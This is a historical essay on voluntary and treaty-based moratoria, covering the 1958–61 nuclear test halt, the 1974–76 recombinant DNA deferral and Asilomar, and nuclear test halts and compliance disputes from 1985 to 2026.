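On 3 September Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed that the three governments stop atmospheric tests at once, without inspection. The next day the Soviet delegate in Geneva answered by reading out the statement of 30 August, according to a chronology in ICAAD's archive. On 5 September Kennedy ordered underground tests, and the first took place in mid-September.

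The tests that were ready were small, and the White House worried that they would look feeble beside the Soviet ones. Seaborg persuaded Kennedy not to rush into larger devices, and the White House later presented the lack of fallout as a point in its favour. Atmospheric testing took much longer to restart because the United States had dismantled most of its test facilities after 1958. The first atmospheric shot came on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. Even for underground tests, the same chronology found no sign that anyone had authorised the purchase of cables that planners had discussed in July and August.

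Kennedy said of the Soviets in 1961, "If they fooled us once, it is their fault ..." In February 1962 he demanded inspections to detect preparations for tests as well as the tests themselves. In a televised address on 2 March he said that the United States would never again offer an uninspected moratorium.

That demand was harder to meet than those the negotiators had already failed to agree on. A nuclear explosion leaves debris or causes a tremor, but designing a bomb, digging a shaft or keeping a test crew together looks much like the ordinary work of a weapons laboratory. The United States had also refused to give up such work, as its 30 waiting designs showed.

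### Whether Moscow broke a promise

The Soviet Union had pledged not to resume testing unless the Western Powers did. The United States and Britain had not resumed, so the Soviet Union broke its pledge unless France, which had tested, counted as a Western Power. Eisenhower's statement that the United States was free to test did not meet the Soviet condition, because only actual tests would release Moscow from its pledge. The hydronuclear experiments at Los Alamos might have met it under a strict definition of a test, but Moscow did not know about them.

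Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, told the United Nations that the Western powers "in fact have not stopped" their explosions, which could only mean the French tests. The wording of the Soviet pledge could cover French tests, but Moscow's conduct counts against that reading. The Soviet government made the pledge when France's plans were public, kept it after four French tests, and in June 1961 still named American testing as the trigger. The 1959 statement containing the pledge also offered to conclude a permanent ban at once with the American and British governments.

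The Soviet Union broke no agreement by resuming tests, because none existed, and unlike the United States it had never promised to announce a resumption first. Preparing in secret while negotiating in Geneva was an affront to the other delegations, but it violated no commitment.

### Weighing the explanations

CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists technical doubts about verification and domestic pressure to test among the reasons the moratorium ended. Doubts about verification explain why there was no treaty, but they explain the Soviet decision poorly, since the Soviet Union tested in the open, where the American network worked best. The Russian list of 1996 shows no Soviet test between November 1958 and September 1961. Perfect monitoring would therefore have cleared Moscow of suspicion and weakened Brown's argument, but it would not have changed what Khrushchev stood to gain from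 open tests.

Poor monitoring may have contributed indirectly. Because nobody could rule out secret Soviet tests, Americans who wanted to resume testing could use that possibility to argue for it in public. The Panofsky panel complained that statements in the press had been misleading and revealing. A Soviet leader who followed those statements could have concluded that the United States would soon resume testing, and by August he would have been right about Kennedy's intentions. But Khrushchev told his scientists on 10 July that Soviet testing would resume, before Kennedy had heard from the panel.

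The French tests look more like a pretext than a cause. Khrushchev explained his decision to Nehru by the threat of war over Germany, then mentioned the French tests as evidence of Western hypocrisy. The tests did make the halt less attractive to the Soviet Union, because it compared itself with the Western bloc as a whole. Khrushchev told Nehru that the Soviet Union had carried out less than a third as many explosions as Britain, America and France together.

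The Berlin crisis best explains the timing. Khrushchev's threats in Vienna, the Kremlin meeting and the first test all fell within three months, and Khrushchev gave the crisis as his reason. Wellerstein adds that Khrushchev had few missiles that could reach the United States and thought Kennedy was weak, so he had a motive to frighten the country by other means. But the U-2 crisis of 1960 had wrecked a summit without ending the halt in testing, so a crisis alone was not enough. A wish to frighten the United States also does not explain the dozens of smaller explosions that produced data for weapons designers.

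The backlog of untested designs explains the size of the Soviet series. Most American experts thought its pace required at least a year of preparation, which would mean that preparation began before Kennedy took office. Yet the Soviet team built its largest bomb in about four months, partly because it found a casing left over from a cancelled 1956 project. The pace may reflect a standing readiness to test rather than an early decision to break the halt. If so, the Soviet Union could resume testing within two months of a sudden crisis, while the United States could not begin a comparable series until the next spring. Whatever the original motive, that head start increased the advantage of ending the halt first.

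### The treaty of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on 5 August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not cover underground tests because the parties could not agree on inspections. By the end of 1962 Khrushchev was willing to allow two or three inspections a year, according to the National Security Archive (2003). The Americans had reduced their demand from 20 to between eight and ten, and Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides agreed on how inspectors would work. Khrushchev would not accept more than three.

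The difference between three and five inspections was too small to matter much for detection. The Fisk group had calculated that placing the planned control posts mainly in earthquake zones would cut the number of unidentified Soviet tremors above the proposed threshold from 30–60 a year to 14–18. Three inspections would then have covered about a fifth of the tremors, compared with 5–10% under the original layout. Moving the posts would have improved detection more than adding two or three inspections.

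The number of inspections mattered for other reasons. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection wanted to bring in spies, and he later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy needed the votes of senators who wanted strict verification, and the Joint Chiefs could have blocked any treaty by testifying against it.

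Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the verification problem, because each side could detect the other kinds of tests with its own instruments. The Panofsky panel had also found in 1961 that a restriction to underground tests would not seriously impair weapons development, although some tests would become harder and more expensive. The negotiators in Moscow needed only twelve days to reach agreement, and both countries went on to make underground testing routine.

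The Joint Chiefs supported the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty on conditions that reflected the experience of 1961. One of these, Safeguard C, required the United States to stay ready to test in the forbidden environments, so that it would not again need months to respond. A party could withdraw with three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Unlike the declarations of 1959, the treaty specified what would release a party, though each party decided for itself whether that condition was met. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. None of the three original parties withdrew.

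## The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–1976

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain genetic experiments. No government or treaty required them to stop. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and historians know of nobody who broke it.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms in a test tube. To copy it, they usually attach the foreign piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign DNA and may make the protein that the foreign gene encodes. By 1973 joining DNA had become easy because the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and these attach to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme.

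The fear arose because most laboratories used *E. coli*, and other strains of it live in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, telephoned Berg to object that such bacteria might spread tumour genes among people. Berg had postponed that part of the work by the autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), a history by the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) at the time of the controversy.

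Nobody knew whether the danger was real. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and the cancer rate among the several million people who received them had not changed. But Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that when Berg tested his own staff in 1973, all of them had antibodies to SV40, which showed that they had been exposed, though none had fallen ill.

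That June, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids and grown the result in *E. coli*. The participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. He and six others met for one day in April 1974. Berg recalled that one of them, Norton Zinder, said they would tell people not to do these experiments "if we had any guts at all".

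### The letter of July 1974

The committee announced its answer at a press conference on 18 July, and *Science* printed it on 26 July. The Asilomar conference of February 1975 ended the halt, although many accounts credit the conference with starting it. Yi's introduction makes the same mistake, but his narrative gives the right order.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins where their strain had lacked it, or combine resistances to useful drugs in ways not found in nature. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The paper asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" plans to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, because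 many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses.

The group gave two versions of the condition for ending the deferral. Near the start of its letter, the deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. At the end, it would last only until scientists had made "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and had reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The second version is easier to meet, and neither specified who would decide whether it had been met. But the group also asked for an international meeting early in 1975, and in practice that meeting made the decision.

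Unlike the naval treaties, the moratorium had no clause releasing scientists if a rival went ahead, because the deferral depended on what was known about the hazards. It was conditional only in the looser sense that Berg's group asked others to "join" its members in holding back. The members probably would not have continued for long if other laboratories had openly refused.

The halt also did not cover much of the research, including the work with the most obvious commercial promise. In May 1974 the *New York Times* had reported that John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to grow frog DNA in bacteria, and that bacteria might one day make insulin. That kind of work used animal DNA, so it was subject only to the request to weigh plans carefully.

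### From a halt to graded containment

About 150 scientists, some 60 from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. The published summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), identifies the main issue as whether to end the pause. Time's *Doomsday* describes four lawyers, led by Daniel Singer, warning the scientists that a technician could sue the head of a laboratory after an accident, and that an escaped organism could be a legal as well as a medical disaster.

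The participants agreed, over the objections of some prominent members, to resume most of the work under strict precautions. They would match the precautions to the estimated danger and keep deferring the few experiments that seemed too dangerous under any precautions. *Trust in Science* describes the conference as refining the ban and partly lifting it. According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research as soon as the meeting ended.

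The full guidelines took effect on 23 June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) sets out their two scales, and every permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed a level on each. Singer, a biochemist at NIH, had co-chaired the 1973 conference where Boyer spoke.

The physical scale ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, an isolated facility of the kind used for the most dangerous germs. P3 required safety cabinets and a laboratory at lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air leaked in, not out.

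The biological scale relied on weakening the organism. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the gut. EK2 meant a strain and plasmid altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. EK3 meant an EK2 system that animal tests had confirmed to be safe.

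The rules let researchers relax containment as they produced evidence of safety. A researcher who wanted to copy the rat insulin gene from a mixture of all the rat's DNA needed P3 and EK2, because the mixture might contain an unknown harmful gene. If she first purified the gene until it made up 99% of the sample, and showed that no harmful genes were present, she could lower either requirement by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once she had a well-studied bacterial colony carrying only that gene, she could work at P2 and EK1.

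Cloning the human insulin gene from a mixture of human DNA, by contrast, required either a P4 facility with an EK2 system or a P3 facility with an EK3 system. NIH had not certified any EK3 system by January 1977, so the work could take place only in the few P4 facilities.

| Experiment in *E. coli* | Request of July 1974 | Guidelines of June 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Giving bacteria a new drug resistance | Defer | Banned if it could make a drug useless against disease |
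| Adding genes for very potent toxins | Defer | Banned |
| Adding DNA from animal viruses | Defer | P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3; banned for the more dangerous viruses |
| Adding mixed rat DNA | Weigh carefully | P3 with EK2 |
| Adding mixed human DNA | Weigh carefully | P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3 |

The end of the halt loosened the rules for virus research but tightened them for research on animal genes. A biologist who wanted to make insulin in bacteria, for example, faced stricter rules in 1976 than in 1974.

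NIH enforced the guidelines through its funding. NIH (1976) applied them to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Applicants had to estimate the hazards, describe their precautions and certify that they had suitable facilities, and each institution had to set up a biohazard committee. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and two other agencies had said that the guidelines would cover their grantees. Companies that used their own money could ignore the guidelines. Britain wrote separate rules, which banned no experiment outright.

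### Whether everyone complied

Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists had "universally observed" the moratorium, despite widespread consternation about it. The National Library of Medicine uses the same phrase. Cook-Deegan writes more cautiously that no violations of the voluntary phase are known.

The committee had no inspectors, and it did not ask laboratories to register their work or report what they had stopped. The evidence that laboratories complied is that no deferred experiment appeared in print and no colleague, rival or reporter exposed one. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a breach was to become known. For example, if someone had expected two breaches across the field, each with an even chance of becoming known, then on simple assumptions hearing of none should lower the expected number to one.

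The need to publish gave only limited protection against secret violations of the moratorium. Scientists gain credit only for work they publish, but a paper doesn't necessarily show when its experiments were done. A laboratory could have run a deferred experiment during the seven-month halt, then repeated or reported it once the rules changed. The best reason to doubt that many did so is that experiments with animal viruses still required very strict containment after the halt, so a laboratory without it would have had trouble explaining its results.

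In 1977, Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months, breached the NIH guidelines at UCSF while trying to copy the rat insulin gene. He used a new plasmid, pBR322, which NIH's advisory committee had provisionally approved in January but NIH's director had not yet certified. The guidelines required certification, but Ullrich had heard of the committee's decision by telephone through another laboratory and apparently did not know the difference between provisional approval and certification. His colleague Peter Seeburg used the same plasmid for the rat growth hormone gene.

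Ullrich began on 16 January. The laboratory learned on 4 February that NIH had not certified the plasmid, but it kept working and confirmed in early March that it had the insulin gene. William Rutter, the department head, discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director, and Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then repeated the work with a plasmid that NIH certified on 18 April. The university announced the success on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt.

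The public learned of the breach on 30 September, when a *Science* reporter wrote about it. Rumours had already led the university to investigate. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that other scientists were asking how the group had finished so fast, since a Harvard team doing similar work was taking much longer. Yi adds that the published experiment was complete only three weeks after NIH certified the plasmid named in the paper, which led some to suspect that the group had not done it as described.

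Investigations by the university and NIH ended without action. More facts came out almost two decades later, when the university sued the drug company Eli Lilly over an insulin patent and the judge's findings cast doubt on the earlier inquiries. The parties still disputed what the group had done after it learned of its mistake. The breach posed no real danger, because pBR322 turned out to be safer than the plasmid that replaced it. NIH certified pBR322 in July 1977.

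Several people knew about the breach in this case, yet it took more than half a year to come out, even with a written rule, a federal office, competitors and heavy press attention. Of these checks, the voluntary halt had only competitors.

A second accusation was a false alarm. Through a freedom-of-information request, an environmental group discovered that NIH had no signed agreement on file for Charles Thomas of Harvard, who openly called the dangers imaginary. NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months, then cleared him because his laboratory had followed the rules and the fault lay in the paperwork. The system continued despite the false alarm, whereas in the repeated game described at the start, a false alarm ended the agreement for everyone.

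The first known deliberate breach came in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. He resigned as department chairman and lost several grants.

### Why the halt held

The field was small, and its leaders knew one another. They had been arguing about the hazards of work with *E. coli* and tumour viruses since at least 1971, when, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Berg and about eighty others debated them over beer at a summer school in Sicily. Before publishing its letter, Berg's group of seven added four signatories, Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, who had all done experiments that the letter cited as reasons for concern. The people with the most to lose from the halt had therefore publicly agreed to it.

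The scientists were close, but they were still rivals. In 1971 James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and later one of the eleven signatories, threatened to force a young NIH scientist, Andrew Lewis, to share samples of a hybrid virus. Lewis wanted recipients to accept precautions first, and NIH eventually backed Lewis.

Lewis's dispute shows how a supplier can enforce restraint. At first the technique needed six enzymes, and Mertz thought probably no laboratory outside Stanford had them all. In the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025), she recalls that her discovery reduced the number to two and put the technique within reach of "a bright high school student". By 1974 Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, and Cohen had the plasmid used in the first successful experiments, so scientists who wanted these materials had to request them. Time reports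 that some of the requests for plasmids came from people planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, which shocked him.

The requests show that the temptation was real and gave the organisers early warning of what others intended. But controlling supply was a weak barrier by itself, because anyone who already had a plasmid could grow more of it, and EcoRI had reached several laboratories by 1972.

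Public money probably mattered less during the halt than afterwards. NIH paid for most of the research, and scientists knew it could withdraw its support, but it had not yet made the deferral a condition of its grants. Ullrich's team broke the conditions that NIH later imposed.

The halt's short duration is a better explanation. The scientists knew from the start that a meeting would review it early in 1975, so complying delayed their experiments by less than a year. A fixed end date had left the naval powers little reason to comply in 1936, but it was less of a danger here because the scientists would go on judging one another's papers and grant applications for decades. Length alone, however, cannot explain why scientists kept to the halt but not always to the guidelines that followed. Ullrich began his experiment less than seven months after the guidelines took effect, when they had been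 in force no longer than the halt had lasted.

By then the rules covered different experiments. The halt had applied to two fairly clear types, neither of them needed to make insulin. The guidelines applied to the insulin gene itself, which several groups were racing to copy, and compliance could depend on distinctions as fine as that between an approved plasmid and a certified one. Yi quotes an observer in Boyer's laboratory, who found that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Greater scrutiny in 1977 also made breaches more likely to come to light, so the contrast in behaviour may be smaller than it looks. Still, the most competitive researchers gave up little by observing the halt, whereas the Soviet Union stood to gain a great deal by testing in 1961.

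### Stanford's patent

Competition continued during the halt. Cohen had described the technique to Stanford's licensing office on 24 June 1974, a few weeks before the Berg letter appeared, and the deadline to apply for a patent was approaching. In November the university applied in the names of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter.

The patent application broke no promise, since the scientists had agreed to defer experiments, not patents. But it embarrassed the people who had called for caution. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked on the early experiments, refused to sign statements that they were not inventors. Morrow wrote to Berg in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. Niels Reimers, who ran the licensing office, noted in February that the discussion concerned how Stanford would look if it filed for a patent while "advising the scientific community to 'go slow'". The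 group considered dropping the application. Berg worried that publicity would derail the talks on safety, and most participants at Asilomar did not know about the application. When Helling asked Cohen about the patent at the conference, Cohen refused to discuss it.

Cohen told critics that he would receive no personal gain and that private companies would otherwise take the profits. In 1976 he added that Stanford would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of their licences, which would have closed the largest gap in NIH's authority. Yi finds little evidence that the requirement worked, citing the race for insulin.

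The race also shows how a rule can redirect competition. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. Copying the human insulin gene from natural DNA required a P4 laboratory, which he did not want to use, so in February 1977 he arranged for chemists to build an artificial gene instead. The guidelines were aimed at unknown fragments of natural DNA, so an artificial gene lawfully avoided the P4 requirement. Genentech's bacteria were making insulin by September 1978. Late that year, NIH began to relax its rules on DNA from higher organisms.

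### Who decided

Critics objected more to who chose the precautions than to the precautions themselves. Berg drew up the invitation list himself, and the guests were leading molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and reporters. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had asked who would control genetic engineering, but did not. David Baltimore, who opened the conference, excluded military uses and the genetic alteration of human beings from discussion. *Dealing With Experts*, from the radical scientists' organisation Science for the People, criticised researchers for discussing safeguards "among themselves".

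Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, distinguishes the radicals' view from that of reformers, who also wanted open discussion but thought scientists should take the lead because they could judge the risks. Some insiders shared part of the radicals' concern. At NIH's public hearing on the draft guidelines, the microbiologist Roy Curtiss, a member of its advisory committee, pointed out that researchers who wrote the rules might seem to have a stake in them.

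Berg and Singer replied in 1995 that they had kept the agenda narrow on purpose because time was short, the danger to public health was more urgent, and applications were "so speculative and certainly not imminent". They also credited the scientists' openness with avoiding restrictive laws, since Congress considered sixteen bills and passed none. Their point about time is reasonable, because the participants barely agreed on laboratory safety in three and a half days and would probably have failed to agree on eugenics or weapons. Their claim that applications were remote is more accurate for human genetic engineering than for commercial uses. Stanford had filed its patent application three months before the conference opened, and at least three participants, Berg, Cohen and Helling, knew about it.

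## Halts in nuclear testing since 1985

The superpowers kept testing underground for more than twenty years after the 1963 treaty before either stopped again. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On 29 July he announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and would extend the halt if the United States stopped too.

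### The Soviet halt of 1985 to 1987

The United States tested again later that month. Reagan's officials argued that the Soviet Union had just finished a burst of tests and could easily pause, much as Eisenhower had complained in 1958. They wanted tests for new warheads and for research on missile defence, and they held that the country had to test for as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence. They also remembered that the Soviet Union had ended the moratorium begun in 1958 by resuming tests in 1961.

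Their remaining objection was that they could not trust the Soviets to comply even with existing limits. A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, and according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments over Soviet cheating held it up in the Senate throughout the Reagan years. Geology caused the dispute as much as politics did. Analysts estimate a test's yield from the magnitude of its tremor, and the conversion depends on the rock. For the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, a common formula is magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons). For Nevada, where the hotter rock below absorbs more of the signal, the constant is about 4.05 instead of 4.45. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would register about 6.1, and the Nevada formula would put its yield at roughly 500 kilotons. American analysts corrected for part of this difference,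 but many seismologists thought they corrected too little.

A complete halt avoids the problem of measuring explosions, because monitors need only detect them. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set out to show that this was possible. In May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that each side's scientists would run seismic stations near the other's test site. Neither government signed the agreement. American seismologists installed their first instruments that July at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the Soviet site, and two more stations followed. A few years earlier, Western negotiators had treated permission to place foreign instruments so close to a Soviet test site as almost unobtainable. The scientists found that the local rock carried high-frequency waves very well, so a few stations inside the country could detect small explosions.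 But the Soviet side had admitted the stations to confirm a halt, and once testing resumed it required the Americans to switch them off during tests.

Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the United States tested more than twenty times. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviet Union held back, but it dropped the measure that autumn, before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik. In December the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

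The halt therefore failed because the other side never joined it, not because anyone cheated or raised a false alarm, but it improved the conditions for a later one. In 1988 each government let the other's experts measure one of its explosions on site, and the treaty limiting tests to 150 kilotons came into force in December 1990.

### The American law of 1992

The Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990. Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk site in August 1991 after years of local protest. Gorbachev declared another one-year halt that October, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, continued it. France suspended its tests in April 1992. When the US Congress debated a halt that summer, Russia and France had already stopped testing.

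LCV's *Nuclear Testing Ban*, a voting guide from an environmental group, describes an amendment that the Senate passed by 68 to 26 on 3 August 1992. Under the amendment, the United States would stop testing for nine months, then could carry out up to 15 tests over three and a quarter years to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons. After 30 September 1996 it could test only if the Commonwealth of Independent States, the association of former Soviet republics, did so. The final law, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 2 October 1992, widened this exception to cover a test by any other country. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes the law as barring American tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", at which point the prohibition "is lifted". The last American test had taken place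 on 23 September 1992.

This trigger is much looser than the one in Article 25 of the 1936 naval treaty. A foreign test of any size sets it off, whether or not it threatens the United States. It has no notice period, no ceiling on the American response, and no provision for restoring the ban. The Senate's version, which only a Russian test would have triggered, would probably still be in force, because Russia has announced no test since 1996. The version that became law covered tests by any country and lapsed within two years. The lapse did not oblige the United States to test, which would still have required a president who wanted a test and funding from Congress.

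On 3 July 1993, when the nine months had run out, President Bill Clinton extended the halt until at least September 1994 and added a second condition, that no other nation test. If one did, he would order the Energy Department to prepare for tests and would ask Congress to approve them. He judged that further tests might bring some improvements but would lead other countries to test and would damage efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. So the United States never used the 15 tests the law allowed.

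### Triggers met but not used

China, which had not joined the halt, tested on 5 October 1993 even though Washington had urged it not to. This met Clinton's condition, and he kept his promise narrowly by ordering preparations for tests without seeking the tests themselves. He extended the halt for another year in March 1994, and in January 1995 extended it until a permanent treaty came into force, provided the powers signed one by the autumn of 1996.

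Several things made it easy for the United States not to test in response. China's test did little to narrow the gap between the two arsenals, since China carried out only 45 tests in total and the United States 1,054. Talks on a comprehensive test ban were due to begin in January 1994. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, would decide whether to extend it, and Washington needed the votes of countries that resented the great powers' tests. An American test in Nevada would have hurt Washington in those negotiations far more than the results could have helped it.

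China tested several more times before the ban opened for signature, and France broke its own halt with six tests in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996. Clinton still did not resume testing. In 1996, Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed loosening the prohibition that was about to take effect. The administration replied that the change risked "delaying or derailing" the talks when a global ban was close, according to the Senate record on GovInfo.

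India's nuclear test on 11 May 1998 lifted the 1992 law's ban on American testing, and Pakistan tested on 28 May. The ban's text remains in the current federal code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons*. Clinton responded with economic sanctions. North Korea tested six times between October 2006 and September 2017, and three more presidents also relied mainly on sanctions. An American test would have put no pressure on any of these governments, and it would have freed Russia and China, whose weapons mattered far more to the United States, to test too. The law treated all foreign tests as equally serious, but presidents considered whether an American test would improve the country's position.

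The naval powers stretched the conditions of Article 21 in the 1930s to keep ships they wanted anyway, whereas American presidents had a clear right to test nuclear weapons and did not want to use it.

By 2018 the official U.S. condition for resuming nuclear tests had shifted from rivals to the country's own arsenal. The first Trump administration pledged not to test "unless necessary to ensure the safety and effectiveness of the U.S. nuclear arsenal", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

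### A treaty not in force

India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in August 1996 at the Geneva conference that negotiated it, where every member had a veto. Its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size in any environment, and a party may withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests.

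The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will come into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and 35 have. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when it needed two-thirds in favour. Russia ratified in 2000 and remains a signatory, but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. Any one of these nine states can keep the treaty from taking effect for the 179 or so that have ratified, so the halt still rests on separate national promises, as the 1959 halt did.

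The treaty doesn't define an explosion. The United States takes it to forbid any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of fission causes more fission than the last. This reading allows subcritical experiments, and the United States had carried out 34 of them by May 2024. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, maintains in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five main nuclear powers all share this reading. The Congressional Research Service, however, cites a National Academies report suggesting that Russia and China might regard some hydronuclear experiments as permitted.

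The test-ban treaty's monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force. In Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, describes a planned total of 337 stations and laboratories. The network detects tremors and sound waves in the air and the oceans, and samples the air for radioactive material. Of the 337 facilities, 170 are seismic stations, which happens to be the number of control posts that the Geneva experts proposed in 1958. Floyd puts the present detection threshold at about half a kiloton, whereas experts eventually expected the 1958 posts to detect underground tests only down to 20 kilotons.

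The network has detected every North Korean test. More than 20 stations recorded the first, in 2006, although the explosion was smaller than a kiloton and the network was far from complete. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected traces of xenon, a gas that fission produces, consistent with a release in North Korea. Stations found no such gas after the 2009 test, and a Japanese station found some only 55 days after the 2013 test. The network could therefore detect the tremors reliably, but whether it could prove that a nuclear explosion had caused them depended partly on luck. This mattered little because North Korea announced its tests.

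India's tests show the other limit, which is the difficulty of detecting small explosions. On 13 May 1998 India announced two more explosions, both well under a kiloton, and seismologists abroad could not detect them.

Inspectors could settle some doubtful cases, but the treaty allows an inspection only once it is in force and 30 of the 51 members of its executive council vote for one. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an inspection in Namibia, using planted evidence.

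### Accusations and orders, 2019–2026

American suspicions have concerned explosions below the monitoring network's detection threshold. Since 2019 the State Department has asserted that Russia has carried out experiments with some nuclear yield. It has also reported "concerns" about activity at Lop Nur, China's old test site. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, the department criticised China in its 2020 report for blocking access to data from Chinese monitoring stations.

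On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on nuclear weapons, and Aaron Stein pointed out in their podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that some people took the order to mean missile tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon denied any plan for nuclear explosions. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that Russia would respond in kind if others tested.

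The most specific accusation came on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the American undersecretary of state for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He said China had used decoupling (firing in a large cavity) to hide them. China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies", according to Michigan Public (2026). It later called them a pretext for American tests.

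Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, released details of a magnitude 2.75 tremor that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded about 450 miles from Lop Nur. WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Floyd replied that the station had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart, far below the size at which the network could establish a cause. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang 2026) also reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, could neither confirm nor refute the U.S. claim. The compression waves were strong relative to the shear waves, which fits an explosion, but an earthquake can look the same when the evidence comes mainly from one good station.

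Extrapolating the Semipalatinsk formula to an event this small suggests that magnitude 2.75 corresponds very roughly to 5 tons of explosive packed tightly in hard rock. The National Academies report estimated that a cavity in rock reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a test hidden in one would have released about 100 to 200 tons. That is close to the sizes DiNanno mentioned, but it only shows that his account is possible. An ordinary earthquake could also produce a magnitude of 2.75, and such earthquakes are far more common than hidden tests. Seismologists estimate that about a million earthquakes of magnitude 2 to 3 occur worldwide each year, though few occur near a test site. Lowering the detection threshold catches smaller tests but also adds many more natural events to explain.

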